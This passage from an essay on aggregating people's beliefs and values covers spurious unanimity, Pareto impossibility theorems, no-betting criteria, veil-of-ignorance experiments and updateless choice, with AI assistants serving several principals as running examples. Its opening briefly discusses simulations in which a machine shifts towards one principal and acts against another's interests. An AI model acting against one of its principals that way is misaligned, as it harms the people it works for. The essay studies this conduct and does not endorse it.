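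The principals in these simulations could not leave, so the results show when a principal would be tempted to leave, not what the principal would do. They also suggest that asking principals whether they are still content gives little warning, because the losing principal may be content until just before the machine starts acting against their interests. The weights give an earlier sign, because they shifted a little further towards the first principal after each successful move.

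Critch and Russell accept that their model omits this problem. In the model, the principals choose a policy once and have no further influence, whereas real owners usually keep some control over the machine. Critch and Russell leave that case to future work, and say that explicit bets could make contracts more attractive only if the principals remain willing to honour the contracts after the bets are settled.

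## Screening out agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Alice and Bob both prefer the cake bet to an even split, but only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour. The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, where people's opposed beliefs and opposed wishes cancel out and leave a shared preference. An evaluator who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle has to count the bet as an improvement. To reject it, she needs a version of the principle that excludes the bet but still endorses ordinary agreements.

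### Why one prior can't respect every agreement

Suppose society, or an AI that acts for it, must have a single prior and a single utility function, as each member does, and must find one option at least as good as another whenever every member does. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, found that when people's beliefs differ, such requirements lead to some form of dictatorship or to a contradiction.

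The cake example shows why. Let the robot also hand out treats that matter to only one of its owners.

1. When nothing is uncertain, respecting agreement makes society's utility a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
2. Offer Alice either a treat worth 10 if the cake looks red or a smaller treat for certain. She prefers the first whenever the certain treat is worth less than 9, and Bob doesn't mind either way. If Alice has any weight, society must rank the treats as she does, so it must give red a probability of 0.9.
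3. The same offer to Bob requires society to give red a probability of 0.1.
4. Society has only one prior, so either Alice or Bob must have a weight of zero.

Ignoring Bob meets the requirement, because Alice shares any preference that everyone shares. Under the stronger Pareto principle that Harsanyi used, a treat for Bob that leaves Alice no worse off must count as an improvement, so Bob cannot be ignored. No prior and utility function satisfy this stronger principle.

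Spurious agreements are also common. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) shows that if two people's beliefs differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons. This result holds in the standard model, which assumes a rich supply of possible events.

Critch's policy escapes the theorem because it doesn't keep one prior and one utility function for society. With equal starting weights, it scores an outcome by

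0.45 × Alice's utility + 0.05 × Bob's utility, if the cake looks red
0.05 × Alice's utility + 0.45 × Bob's utility, if the cake looks green

A single evaluator could produce these scores by giving red a probability of 1/2, counting Alice nine times as heavily as Bob if the cake looks red, and doing the reverse if it looks green. The theorem excludes such an evaluator because it requires an outcome to have the same value in every state. Critch's policy can therefore respect every agreement, including the spurious ones. According to Mongin, most writers on the theorem would rather give up the Pareto principle than society's single prior and utility function.

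### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show what is wrong with the Pareto principle. Two men agree to fight, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability p expects p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, so he prefers to fight only if p is above 5/6. If both put their own chances at 85%, each expects to gain 0.1, and the Pareto principle ranks the duel above no duel.

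The two gentlemen can't both have an 85% chance of winning. If the first gentleman's chance is p, his expected utility is 6p − 5 and his opponent's is 1 − 6p, so the total is −4 for every p. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should prevent it.

To avoid this, they count unanimity only where people's beliefs agree. They call an option a lottery if everyone gives the same probabilities to its possible outcomes, and they require society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a linear combination of people's utility functions and society's prior is a linear combination of their priors.

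A rule about agreed probabilities also limits the probabilities society can give to disputed events. If everyone gives an event a probability of 1/2, each person is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event 1/2. With enough events of this kind, society's prior for every other event has to be a linear combination of people's priors.

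The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and it needs further conditions to make them all positive. It also doesn't require the weights on beliefs to match those on utilities, so an evaluator can give an expert more say about the facts without giving more weight to the expert's interests. For the duel, averaging 0.85 and 0.15 gives each gentleman an even chance of winning and an expected loss of 2.

With an averaged prior, the evaluation date matters again, because averaging people's priors and then updating can give a different result from averaging their posteriors. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) gives an example in which one expert assigns probability 0.9 to no outbreak of a disease and 0.1 to a mild one, while another is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. The first is now certain that it is mild, so averaging their posteriors gives "mild" a probability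 of 1/2. If the evaluator instead averages the priors before updating, "mild" gets 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

Yang argues that the two methods should differ, because the outbreak shows that the first expert predicted badly, and someone who sees only the posteriors can't know this. Requiring the methods always to match, along with two conditions about respecting the experts' consensus, again leads to dictatorship, where society must always adopt the same expert's beliefs. This is another reason to record people's priors before the evidence arrives.

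### Asking for one shared belief

Counting only deals in which the parties agree on the probabilities excludes a lot of ordinary business. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe Agnes, who has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30%, but he will supply the $1 million for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Their deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because Barry would gain in expectation at any probability above 1/6, including Agnes's 90%.

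Their no-betting Pareto criterion accepts a change if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone who has something at stake prefers the change by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one probability distribution under which all of them would still prefer it if they shared it.

The start-up passes the criterion. To test the cake bet, let p be a shared probability that the cake looks red. Alice expects 30p from the bet and 20 from an even split, so she gains only if p is above 2/3. Bob expects 30(1 − p), so he gains only if p is below 1/3. No value of p meets both conditions, so the bet fails. The bet's total is also 30 for every p, compared with 40 for the even split.

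The evaluator needs to know people's utilities, but not their beliefs, to check the second condition. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. She can therefore reject a change by finding one set of weights under which it never raises the sum. Equal weights rule out the cake bet, because the average utility is 15 with the bet and 20 with the even split, whichever colour appears.

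People who agree to a deal that fails the screen also reveal enough about their beliefs for a bookmaker to make money from them. By accepting the cake bet, Alice and Bob show that she gives red a probability above 2/3 and he gives green a probability above 2/3. Suppose they value small sums of money in proportion to the amount. The bookmaker could then sell Alice a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if the cake looks red, and sell Bob one at the same price that pays 1 if it looks green. He collects 1.2 and pays out 1 whichever colour it looks. He couldn't count on doing this with Agnes and Barry, because they would both accept the start-up deal even if they had the same beliefs.

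The criterion only removes a reason to favour the bet. It doesn't rank the even split above the bet, so an evaluator who wants that conclusion has to compare the totals or use some other welfare standard.

It also has a loophole, because the shared belief can be one that nobody involved finds plausible. Suppose the robot's owners add a clause to the bet that gives each of them a whole cake if the cake looks blue. Both are sure it won't look blue. But if they shared a prior of 1/2 for blue and 1/4 for each of the other colours, both would expect 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 30 = 22.5, so the amended bet passes.

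Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong consider only beliefs that are weighted averages of the ones people hold. That restriction would close the loophole, since no average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives blue any probability. Gilboa and colleagues chose not to impose it, reasoning that if people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so all of them may be. They also mention a stricter proposal by Gabrielle Gayer, which requires that everyone gain under each person's beliefs.

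| What the test requires, besides a gain for everyone by their own beliefs | Cake bet | Cake bet with the blue clause | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone agrees on the probabilities | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| All gain under some shared belief | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| All gain under some average of their beliefs | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| All gain under each person's beliefs | Fails | Fails | Passes |

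A sensible middle course for an evaluator is to accept any shared belief that someone is prepared to defend with evidence, even if no party to the deal holds it. The blue clause then fails unless someone has a reason to expect a blue cake.

### Disagreements about taste

Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity goes further than the no-betting criterion. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life and would welcome that. The other expects only a little more convenience and would hate to lose that way of life. Mongin says their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, because the organisation would have to base its decision on the groups' reasons, which conflict.

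In a second version, everybody knows the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each thinks the bridge is worth having overall. Mongin rejects this agreement too, although nobody is mistaken about the facts.

Gilboa and colleagues accept agreement that rests on different tastes. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they both gain by swapping fruit, and an observer has no reason to talk either of them out of it. Two people who bet on the price of oil may expect the same gains in utility as the fruit traders, but at least one of them has the wrong probability. Separating tastes from beliefs seems better than applying Mongin's test. Almost any compromise between people with different values would fail that test, including many that an AI with several principals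 would have to make.

### The case for letting people bet

Alice and Bob could reply that they never asked for a shared belief. Each knows what the other thinks and still expects 27 from the bet. If the evaluator forbids it, she overrides both and leaves each worse off by their own estimates. She can point out that the bet lowers the total under every prior, but neither was trying to maximise it, and each thinks someone who accepted the risk will bear the loss.

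The strength of this reply depends partly on what probabilities are. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion makes no sense to someone who regards probabilities as just part of a mathematical description of a person's preferences. On that view, Alice's 0.9 can't be mistaken any more than a liking for apples can. The same would be true if a probability measured how much a person cares about each possible world, as Wei Dai suggested in discussing policy alignment. At the other extreme, if people could measure probabilities objectively, they would stop disagreeing and the criterion would have nothing to exclude. The criterion is useful for questions between these extremes, where beliefs can be wrong but nobody can yet show which ones are.

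The reply is a convincing reason to allow some bets. Two adults who risk only their own shares of a cake can reasonably expect a robot to do what they both ask. But that doesn't mean an evaluator should report the bet as a gain in welfare. She also has less reason to defer to the parties if other people will bear some of the losses.

The verdict also depends on what would happen without the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob can't agree to halve the cake and would otherwise fight over it, ruining so much that each ends up with 10. Alice then gains from the bet if p is above 1/3, and Bob gains if p is below 2/3. A shared belief of 1/2 meets both conditions, so the same bet now passes. Similarly, if the nations Critch has in mind would otherwise race to build separate AIs, a shared AI that settles their disagreements by betting may benefit both of them under one prior, even though a fixed compromise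 would have a higher total.

### When people agree because each knows too little

People can also agree about the probabilities and still mislead an evaluator. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. Each person thinks the other probably drew black, so somebody who drew black says 0.9 and somebody who drew white says 0.1.

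If both say 0.1, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even. Any weighted average of their answers is still 0.1, and they would both accept a bet that is certain to lose. Mongin and Marcus Pivato later named this problem complementary ignorance. It also affects the restricted Pareto principle, since people may agree on a probability only because they have different private information (*Bayesian social aggregation*, 2024). The no-betting criterion doesn't screen it out either, because both people gain under their shared belief about the event.

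Something similar could happen when a company deploys an AI system. Suppose the system fails only if engineers have updated exactly one of two components, and updates are rare. Each component's engineer knows that hers has been updated and thinks the other probably hasn't. Both report a 90% chance of failure, but the system works because both components have been updated.

The two engineers only have to tell each other what they think. Once each hears that the other also expects a failure, she can work out that the other component has been updated too, and both change their minds. In more complicated cases, one exchange may not be enough. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, there is a case in which the agreement is still misleading. Collecting the underlying evidence is safer than collecting only the probabilities.

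### Giving society a set of priors

Society might avoid dictatorship by holding a set of priors instead of one. Eric Danan and three co-authors showed in 2016 that if society must respect every agreement, its set has to lie inside the overlap of the sets of everyone with positive weight. So society still has to ignore somebody when people's sets don't overlap, as with Alice's and Bob's separate ranges for red.

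They also studied a weaker principle, which applies only when people agree about how good the relevant outcomes are. Under it, every prior in society's set must be a weighted average of people's priors, but society can give everyone's utilities a positive weight. The principle doesn't apply to the cake bet, because Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes, so society can prefer the even split.

Recent theorems show that making the people or society less decisive helps little if the same agreements still count. The latest version of *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, from February 2026, lets people find some priors more plausible than others. Each prior p has a margin c(p), which is zero for the most plausible priors and larger for the rest. A prior can stop someone from preferring an option only if the expected loss under that prior is larger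 than the margin. Even with this flexibility, respecting every agreement requires everyone with positive weight to share a most plausible prior.

Suppose Alice finds 0.50 the most plausible probability of red, Bob finds 0.51 the most plausible, and both take every value from 0.4 to 0.6 seriously. Society's margin for each prior must be at least as large as Alice's margin times her weight, and at least as large as Bob's margin times his. Society's margin must also be zero for some prior, which is impossible if both weights are positive, so society must ignore either Alice or Bob.

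Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find a similar problem even when everybody has the same set of priors. They require society to respect shared doubt, meaning that if nobody finds X at least as good as Y, society shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in the first state, and −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob in the second. Both think the probability of the first state lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

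Under the prior 0.8, the reform is worth +10 to Ann, so she doesn't judge the status quo to be at least as good. Under the prior 0.2, it is worth +10 to Bob, so he doesn't either. Society should therefore not judge the status quo to be at least as good, even though the sum of their utilities under the reform is −40 in both states. Ann and Bob have identical beliefs, but their agreement is spurious because each relies on a different prior from the same set. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the requirement makes society ignore everyone's tastes except one person's, unless it counts only people who hold the same single prior.

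Their 2026 paper on people who are unsure of their own tastes shows that differences in belief cause the problem. In that paper's setting, everyone accepts the same probabilities, and Kurata and Nakamura's requirement of respecting shared doubt doesn't force society to ignore anybody.

Society also avoids dictatorship if it respects shared doubt only when people's tastes agree. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in one state and −70 in the other, so it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann's range for that probability is 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither will say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. The 2016 principle would still let society adopt 0.8 as its only prior and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by requiring society to keep some weighted average of every combination of people's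 priors. Society must then include at least one value between Bob's 0.3 and Ann's 0.6, and the reform is a mistake under any such value.

In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson suggest that the no-betting criterion may be too narrow for people who have a set of priors instead of a single one. Suppose one farmer earns 2 in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, another earns the reverse, and they agree to take 1 each. If their utility is proportional to money, the first gains only if the probability of a wet year is below 1/2, and the second only if it is above 1/2, so no single probability makes both gain and the agreement fails the test. But if both think the probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and judge by the worst case, the agreement raises each farmer's expected income in that case from 0.6 to 1. They have the same beliefs and are reducing their risk, so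 it would be odd to call this a bet.

### Testing a claimed unanimous gain

An evaluator who hears that a policy benefits everyone can check the claim as follows:

1. List everyone with something at stake, including people nobody consulted. For each state that matters, write down each person's utility under the policy and under whatever would happen without it.
2. Have the parties share their evidence, and then record what each of them believes.
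3. Check that each expects to gain by those beliefs.
4. Look for a shared belief under which they all gain, and ask whether anybody can defend it.
5. If there is none, look for weights under which the policy never raises the weighted sum. Report the agreement as a bet, and judge the policy on other grounds, such as total welfare under the priors that people can defend.

Suppose a company wants to install a medical assistant in a hospital, and the contract makes the company pay large penalties if the assistant works badly. The table gives each party's utility compared with not installing it.

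| Party | If it works well | If it works badly | Party's probability that it works well | Expected gain | Gains if the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | +10 | −20 | 0.9 | +7 | above 2/3 |
| Hospital | −2 | +6 | 0.5 | +2 | below 3/4 |
| Patients | +5 | −30 | 0.9 | +1.5 | above 6/7 |

The company, the hospital and the patients all expect to gain. If the evaluator considers only the company and the hospital, which signed the contract, the deal passes because both would expect to gain if they shared a probability of 0.7 that the assistant works well. Once she includes the patients, it fails, because the hospital expects to gain only if that probability is below 3/4 and the patients only if it is above 6/7. Weighting the hospital's payoff by 0.8 and the patients' by 0.2 confirms this, since the sum is −0.6 if the assistant works well and −1.2 if it works badly. The hospital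 agreed to the contract because it hopes to collect penalties that are paid only when patients are harmed.

The parties may be able to repair the deal by having the company also pay the hospital 3 when the assistant works well. The hospital then gains in both states, and the company still gains at any probability above about 0.74. All three parties benefit under any shared probability above 6/7. The evaluator still needs evidence that the true probability is that high before approving the contract.

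## Using a veil of ignorance to choose a policy

The managers of the hospital in the last example liked a contract that paid the hospital when patients came to harm. They might have judged it differently if they hadn't known whether they would be managers or patients. Choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance means choosing them as if you didn't know which of the affected people you would be. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that the economists William Vickrey, in 1945, and John Harsanyi, in 1955, used this device to derive principles of social welfare. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in 1971.

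Every veil of ignorance hides who the chooser will be, but some also hide facts about the world. Harsanyi's chooser knows what each person's life would be like under each policy and just doesn't know which life will be hers. Rawls's parties know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their class, talents, generation or idea of a good life, or how their own society has developed. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) calls Harsanyi's veil thin and Rawls's thick.

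### Equal chances or no probabilities

Harsanyi's chooser is an "impartial observer" who imagines an equal chance of being each person. When she imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's tastes as well as Ann's circumstances. She also has to compare lives, for example by deciding whether it is better to be Ann with a bad back or Bob with a boring job. If she then maximises expected utility, she scores a policy π for n people by

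W(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Uᵢ(π)

where Uᵢ(π) is person i's expected utility on the common scale that her comparisons provide. This is average utility, which ranks policies in the same order as the total as long as the policy doesn't affect how many people there are. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* treats it as a separate argument from his aggregation theorem, which reached a weighted sum through the ex ante Pareto principle.

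Rawls thought that people behind the veil would have no grounds for assigning any probability, even an equal one, to being a particular person. Since they would have to live with the result, he expected them to make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, he thought they would choose principles that give everyone the same basic rights and liberties, and that count inequalities as just only if there is equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls meant these principles for a society's main institutions, so using maximin to choose an AI's policy goes further than he did.

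Suppose an AI assistant allocates nurses' time among three patients. Carol is the sickest, and an hour of a nurse's time helps her less than it would help Ann or Bob. The table gives each patient's resulting welfare.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Carol | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the most good in total | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Leave nobody below 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Help the worst off first | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

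Harsanyi's observer chooses the first policy, and a maximin chooser chooses the third. Suppose someone who maximizes expected utility has probability q of being Carol and is otherwise equally likely to be Ann or Bob. The first policy is best when q is below 5/9, the second when q is between 5/9 and 2/3, and the third when q is above 2/3, so she would choose the third only if she were unusually pessimistic about who she will be.

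Maximin is therefore the worst-case rule for sets of priors, applied to the set of all possible distributions over identities. For any policy, the worst of these distributions makes the chooser certain to be the person who does worst under it. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and an aversion to risk and unknown probabilities. Harsanyi objected that sensible people don't make decisions this way. If a fourth policy gave each patient 3.1, maximin would rank it above the third policy, even though Carol would gain only 0.1 and Ann would lose 1.9. *Justice After Identity* concludes that not knowing who one will be doesn't by itself establish that the worst off should have priority. That seems right, because Harsanyi and Rawls reached different answers by giving similarly ignorant choosers different decision rules.

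### Accidents of birth and life chances

Harsanyi's observer also has no preference for giving people fair chances, which was Diamond's objection to adding up utilities. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) trace this to Harsanyi's assumption that the observer treats two kinds of lottery alike. The first is an imaginary lottery over whom she will be, which they call accidents of birth. The second is the real lottery each person faces over what happens to them, which they call life chances.

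If the observer may treat them differently, axioms similar to Harsanyi's lead to "generalized utilitarianism":

W(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ(π))

Each φᵢ is an increasing function that the observer applies to person i's expected utility before averaging. Suppose every φᵢ is the square root. In Diamond's example of Ann, Bob and a prize worth 4, giving the prize to Ann scores ½(√4 + √0) = 1. Tossing a coin for it gives each person an expected utility of 2 and scores √2, or about 1.41, so the observer prefers the toss.

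To see what Harsanyi's assumption does, compare two ways of having an even chance of 4 or 0:

1. The observer is equally likely to be someone who gets 4 for certain or someone who gets 0 for certain. This is worth ½φ(4) + ½φ(0).
2. Whoever she is, she faces a coin toss between 4 and 0. This is worth φ(2).
3. If she must be indifferent between them, φ(2) has to be the average of φ(4) and φ(0).
4. The same must hold for any other pair of utilities and any other odds, so φ has to be a straight line, and W becomes a sum again.

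Grant and colleagues also wanted to allow for people's different attitudes to risk. Suppose the observer thinks that being Ann with any given income is as good as being Bob with that income. Ann values an even chance of 100 or nothing as much as 25 for sure, while Bob values it as much as 50 for sure. The observer would then rather face the gamble as Bob. Harsanyi's assumption rules this out, because it implies that if she is indifferent between being Ann and being Bob at each possible result, she must also be indifferent about who takes the gamble. With a different φ for each person, she can prefer to take it as Bob. Requiring her to be indifferent about which person faces similar risks limits her choice of functions but still leaves room for fairness.

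Someone behind the veil who cares only about their own prospects has a reason to treat giving the prize to Ann and tossing a coin for it alike, because they have a one-half chance of getting it either way. If they prefer the toss, it is probably because they already cared about fairness. Choosing from behind the veil is also a form of ex ante welfare evaluation, so it faces the same objections, including that the chooser may want to toss again after somebody has lost.

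### The veil doesn't supply a prior about the world

An observer who doesn't know who she is still has to predict what each policy will do. Suppose the first policy gives the patients 12, 6 and 0 if the assistant is good at predicting who will benefit from a nurse's time, but 3, 0 and 0 if it isn't. Helping the worst off first gives 5, 4 and 3 either way, an average of 4. If p is the probability that the assistant predicts well, the first policy averages 5p + 1, which is more than 4 only if p is above 0.6. If these are the only two options, an observer who puts p at 0.8 expects an average of 5 from the first policy and chooses it, while one who puts p at 0.4 expects 3 and chooses to help the worst off first, even though neither knows whether she is Ann, Bob or Carol.

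A maximin chooser doesn't need p here, because Carol gets 0 under the first policy either way. But if helping the worst off first could also go wrong and leave Carol at −2, the chooser must either give that failure a probability or assume the worst about the world as well. A chooser who assumes the worst rejects that policy even if it fails only once in a million.

A thicker veil could hide people's opinions about the assistant along with their identities. They would still need a prior, and reasonable people with the same evidence may start from different ones. It is also unclear whose beliefs the observer should use when she imagines being someone else. If she takes on Alice's and Bob's beliefs along with their tastes, she expects 27 from their cake bet whoever she turns out to be, so the veil does not rule out spurious unanimity. If she keeps a single prior of her own, she expects only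 15 from the bet and prefers to halve the cake. An evaluator who uses a veil should therefore hide identities and use one stated prior, or a stated set of priors, for the facts.

### Experiments that favoured the greater good

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, on what people choose when asked to reason this way. One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people, which gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living if the decision-maker pushed and a 1 in 6 chance otherwise. They said what they would want on purely selfish grounds, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. They approved of pushing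 more often than a control group that had seen only the ordinary version.

In another experiment, with 735 participants, a self-driving car could hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its one passenger. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. The control group did a similar exercise with the odds reversed, so both groups had to think about probabilities and take other people's perspectives. The veil group still favoured a car that minimises deaths more than the control group did. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma and in a choice between donating real money to a more effective or a less effective charity.

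In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either would live to 80 if saved. In a study with 414 participants and a replication with 1,276, imagining an even chance of being each patient made people more willing to save the younger one. Older participants opposed this choice without the veil but favoured it with the veil.

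Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that such findings support consequentialist ethics. But the findings do little to decide between Harsanyi and Rawls, because giving priority to the worst off rarely conflicts with the greater good in these dilemmas. In the footbridge and car dilemmas, somebody dies under either option, so the worst position is equally bad. In the ventilator dilemma, the shorter life lasts 25 years if the older patient gets the ventilator and 65 years if the younger one does, so maximin also favours the younger patient.

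### Experiments that favoured the worst off

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested a case where the two principles conflict. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants thought they were people. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. It could either "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control condition knew their fields when they chose, and those in the veil condition learned theirs only afterwards.

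| Study | People recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Same task, larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a live harvesting game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

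An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half the control group had chosen to help the worst off, about 72% of the veil group would have done so. The figure of 9.3 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 37.6.

After the harvest, each participant learned of a new, randomly chosen field and said which principle they would want in a further, hypothetical round. In study 2, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off but now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept to their choice.

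Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains the choices better than fear of ending up in a bad field. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after they had chosen, and people who have just chosen to help the disadvantaged are likely to call that choice fair. The study measured risk attitudes with a general questionnaire, whose answers were less likely to match the choice so closely.

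### Why the results differ

In both sets of experiments, a veil made people less self-serving, but the alternative impartial principle was saving more lives in the car dilemma and helping people in sparse fields in the harvest. The wording may matter too. Huang and colleagues gave participants explicit odds and asked what they would selfishly want, which is close to Harsanyi's set-up. Weidinger and colleagues didn't tell people to be selfish, and one of their two principles described its beneficiaries as disadvantaged. The effect disappeared when they removed the descriptions, though a study of 235 people could have missed a small effect.

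Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, criticise the 2019 experiments for prompting self-interest, because participants who imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian improved their own odds of survival by choosing to save the pedestrians. Martin and two co-authors used a different veil, in which participants had an even chance of being the car's passenger or a pedestrian. In a summary published by the University of Surrey (2022), they argue that this measures utilitarian preferences without inducing selfishness. Participants indeed can't improve their own chance of survival under this veil, because it is one half whichever choice they make. But if there are several pedestrians, the passenger's life gets more weight than any one of theirs, so this veil differs from Harsanyi's, which gives an equal chance of being each person.

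Bruno and colleagues asked 239 Italian participants to choose one of three manoeuvres for a car about to hit three pedestrians. The manoeuvres differed in the chances of survival they gave the passenger and the pedestrians.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrians | Expected survivors | Chosen behind thick veil | Chosen behind thin veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1%, 1%, 99% | 2.00 | 3.8% | 6.2% |
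| Save the most people | 1% | 99%, 99%, 99% | 2.98 | 63.6% | 51.9% |
| Improve the worst chance | 42% | 38%, 38%, 90% | 2.08 | 32.6% | 41.8% |

Behind the thick veil, participants saw the four chances of survival without knowing which belonged to the passenger. Behind the thin veil, they saw which chances belonged to whom but not which person they would be. Bruno and colleagues predicted more support for maximin behind the thick veil but found less. This isn't a clean test of Rawls, because participants could still count the four positions and calculate an average. They also all saw the thick veil first, so the order may have affected their answers.

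Most of these participants chose to save the most people even though a maximin option was available. Improving the worst chance would have meant saving almost one fewer life on average, which is a large loss. People may be willing to help the worst off only when the others lose little by it. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier laboratory studies in which participants supported a guaranteed minimum combined with some maximisation, like the middle policy for Ann, Bob and Carol. An experiment that included such a compromise and varied how much the others lose when the worst off are helped would be more informative than another choice between two options.

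People behind a veil of ignorance may also not agree on one policy. In a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen, described by the Swiss distance-learning university UniDistance, stating one's moral views behind a veil made choices less selfish but more polarised, because people moved further towards whichever they already valued, equality or efficiency. Real participants also can't forget their own lives. *Justice After Identity* points out that a wealthy person behind an imagined veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy.

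### How the veil resembles updateless choice

An updateless agent, which keeps to the policy its prior ranked best, resembles someone who keeps to a principle after the veil lifts. Learning that one is Ann corresponds to seeing the coin land tails. Suppose a policy takes 100 from Ann and gives Bob 10,000, and that utility is proportional to money. For someone behind the veil, equally likely to be Ann or Bob, the policy is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, the same as a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging. The 34% of the veil group in study 2 who stopped prioritizing the worst off when doing so would disadvantage them acted like an agent that refuses to pay after tails.

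The arithmetic is the same, but the reasons for accepting it differ. The agent that pays after tails would itself have received the 10,000 if the coin had landed heads. Ann would never have received Bob's money, because there was never a time when she might have turned out to be Bob. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) uses the veil to justify a measure of fairness for automated decisions, but calls the veil a purely imaginary condition. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss at one time for a larger gain at another.

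The probabilities also have a different basis. Giving Ann a one-half chance of being Bob expresses the moral view that both of them count equally. No experiment could confirm that figure, whereas tossing a coin many times can show whether it is fair. An evaluator who rejects the moral view hasn't made a factual mistake.

An agent that cares only about itself can have a reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, because the predictor rewards agents whose policy is to pay. Ann has no such reason unless other people treat her better for being someone who keeps to impartial principles. If her prior already includes the fact that she is Ann, an updateless Ann who cares only about herself will refuse, just as an agent whose prior includes the result of the toss refuses. One could move her prior back to before she had any evidence of who she was, but it would take a moral argument to show why what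 she would have chosen then should bind her now. Accepting updateless decision theory therefore doesn't commit anyone to the veil, and someone can accept the veil while thinking it irrational to pay after tails.

### Training an AI before its users are known

A developer who trains an assistant before release doesn't know who will use it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses which principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance, and notes that it is too soon to say what form advanced AI will take. It could be a personal assistant, a service owned by a company, or part of a public system such as healthcare. People behind the veil would probably choose different principles for each, though they might endorse some for all three. Much of this uncertainty is about the world, so the developer needs a prior for that too.

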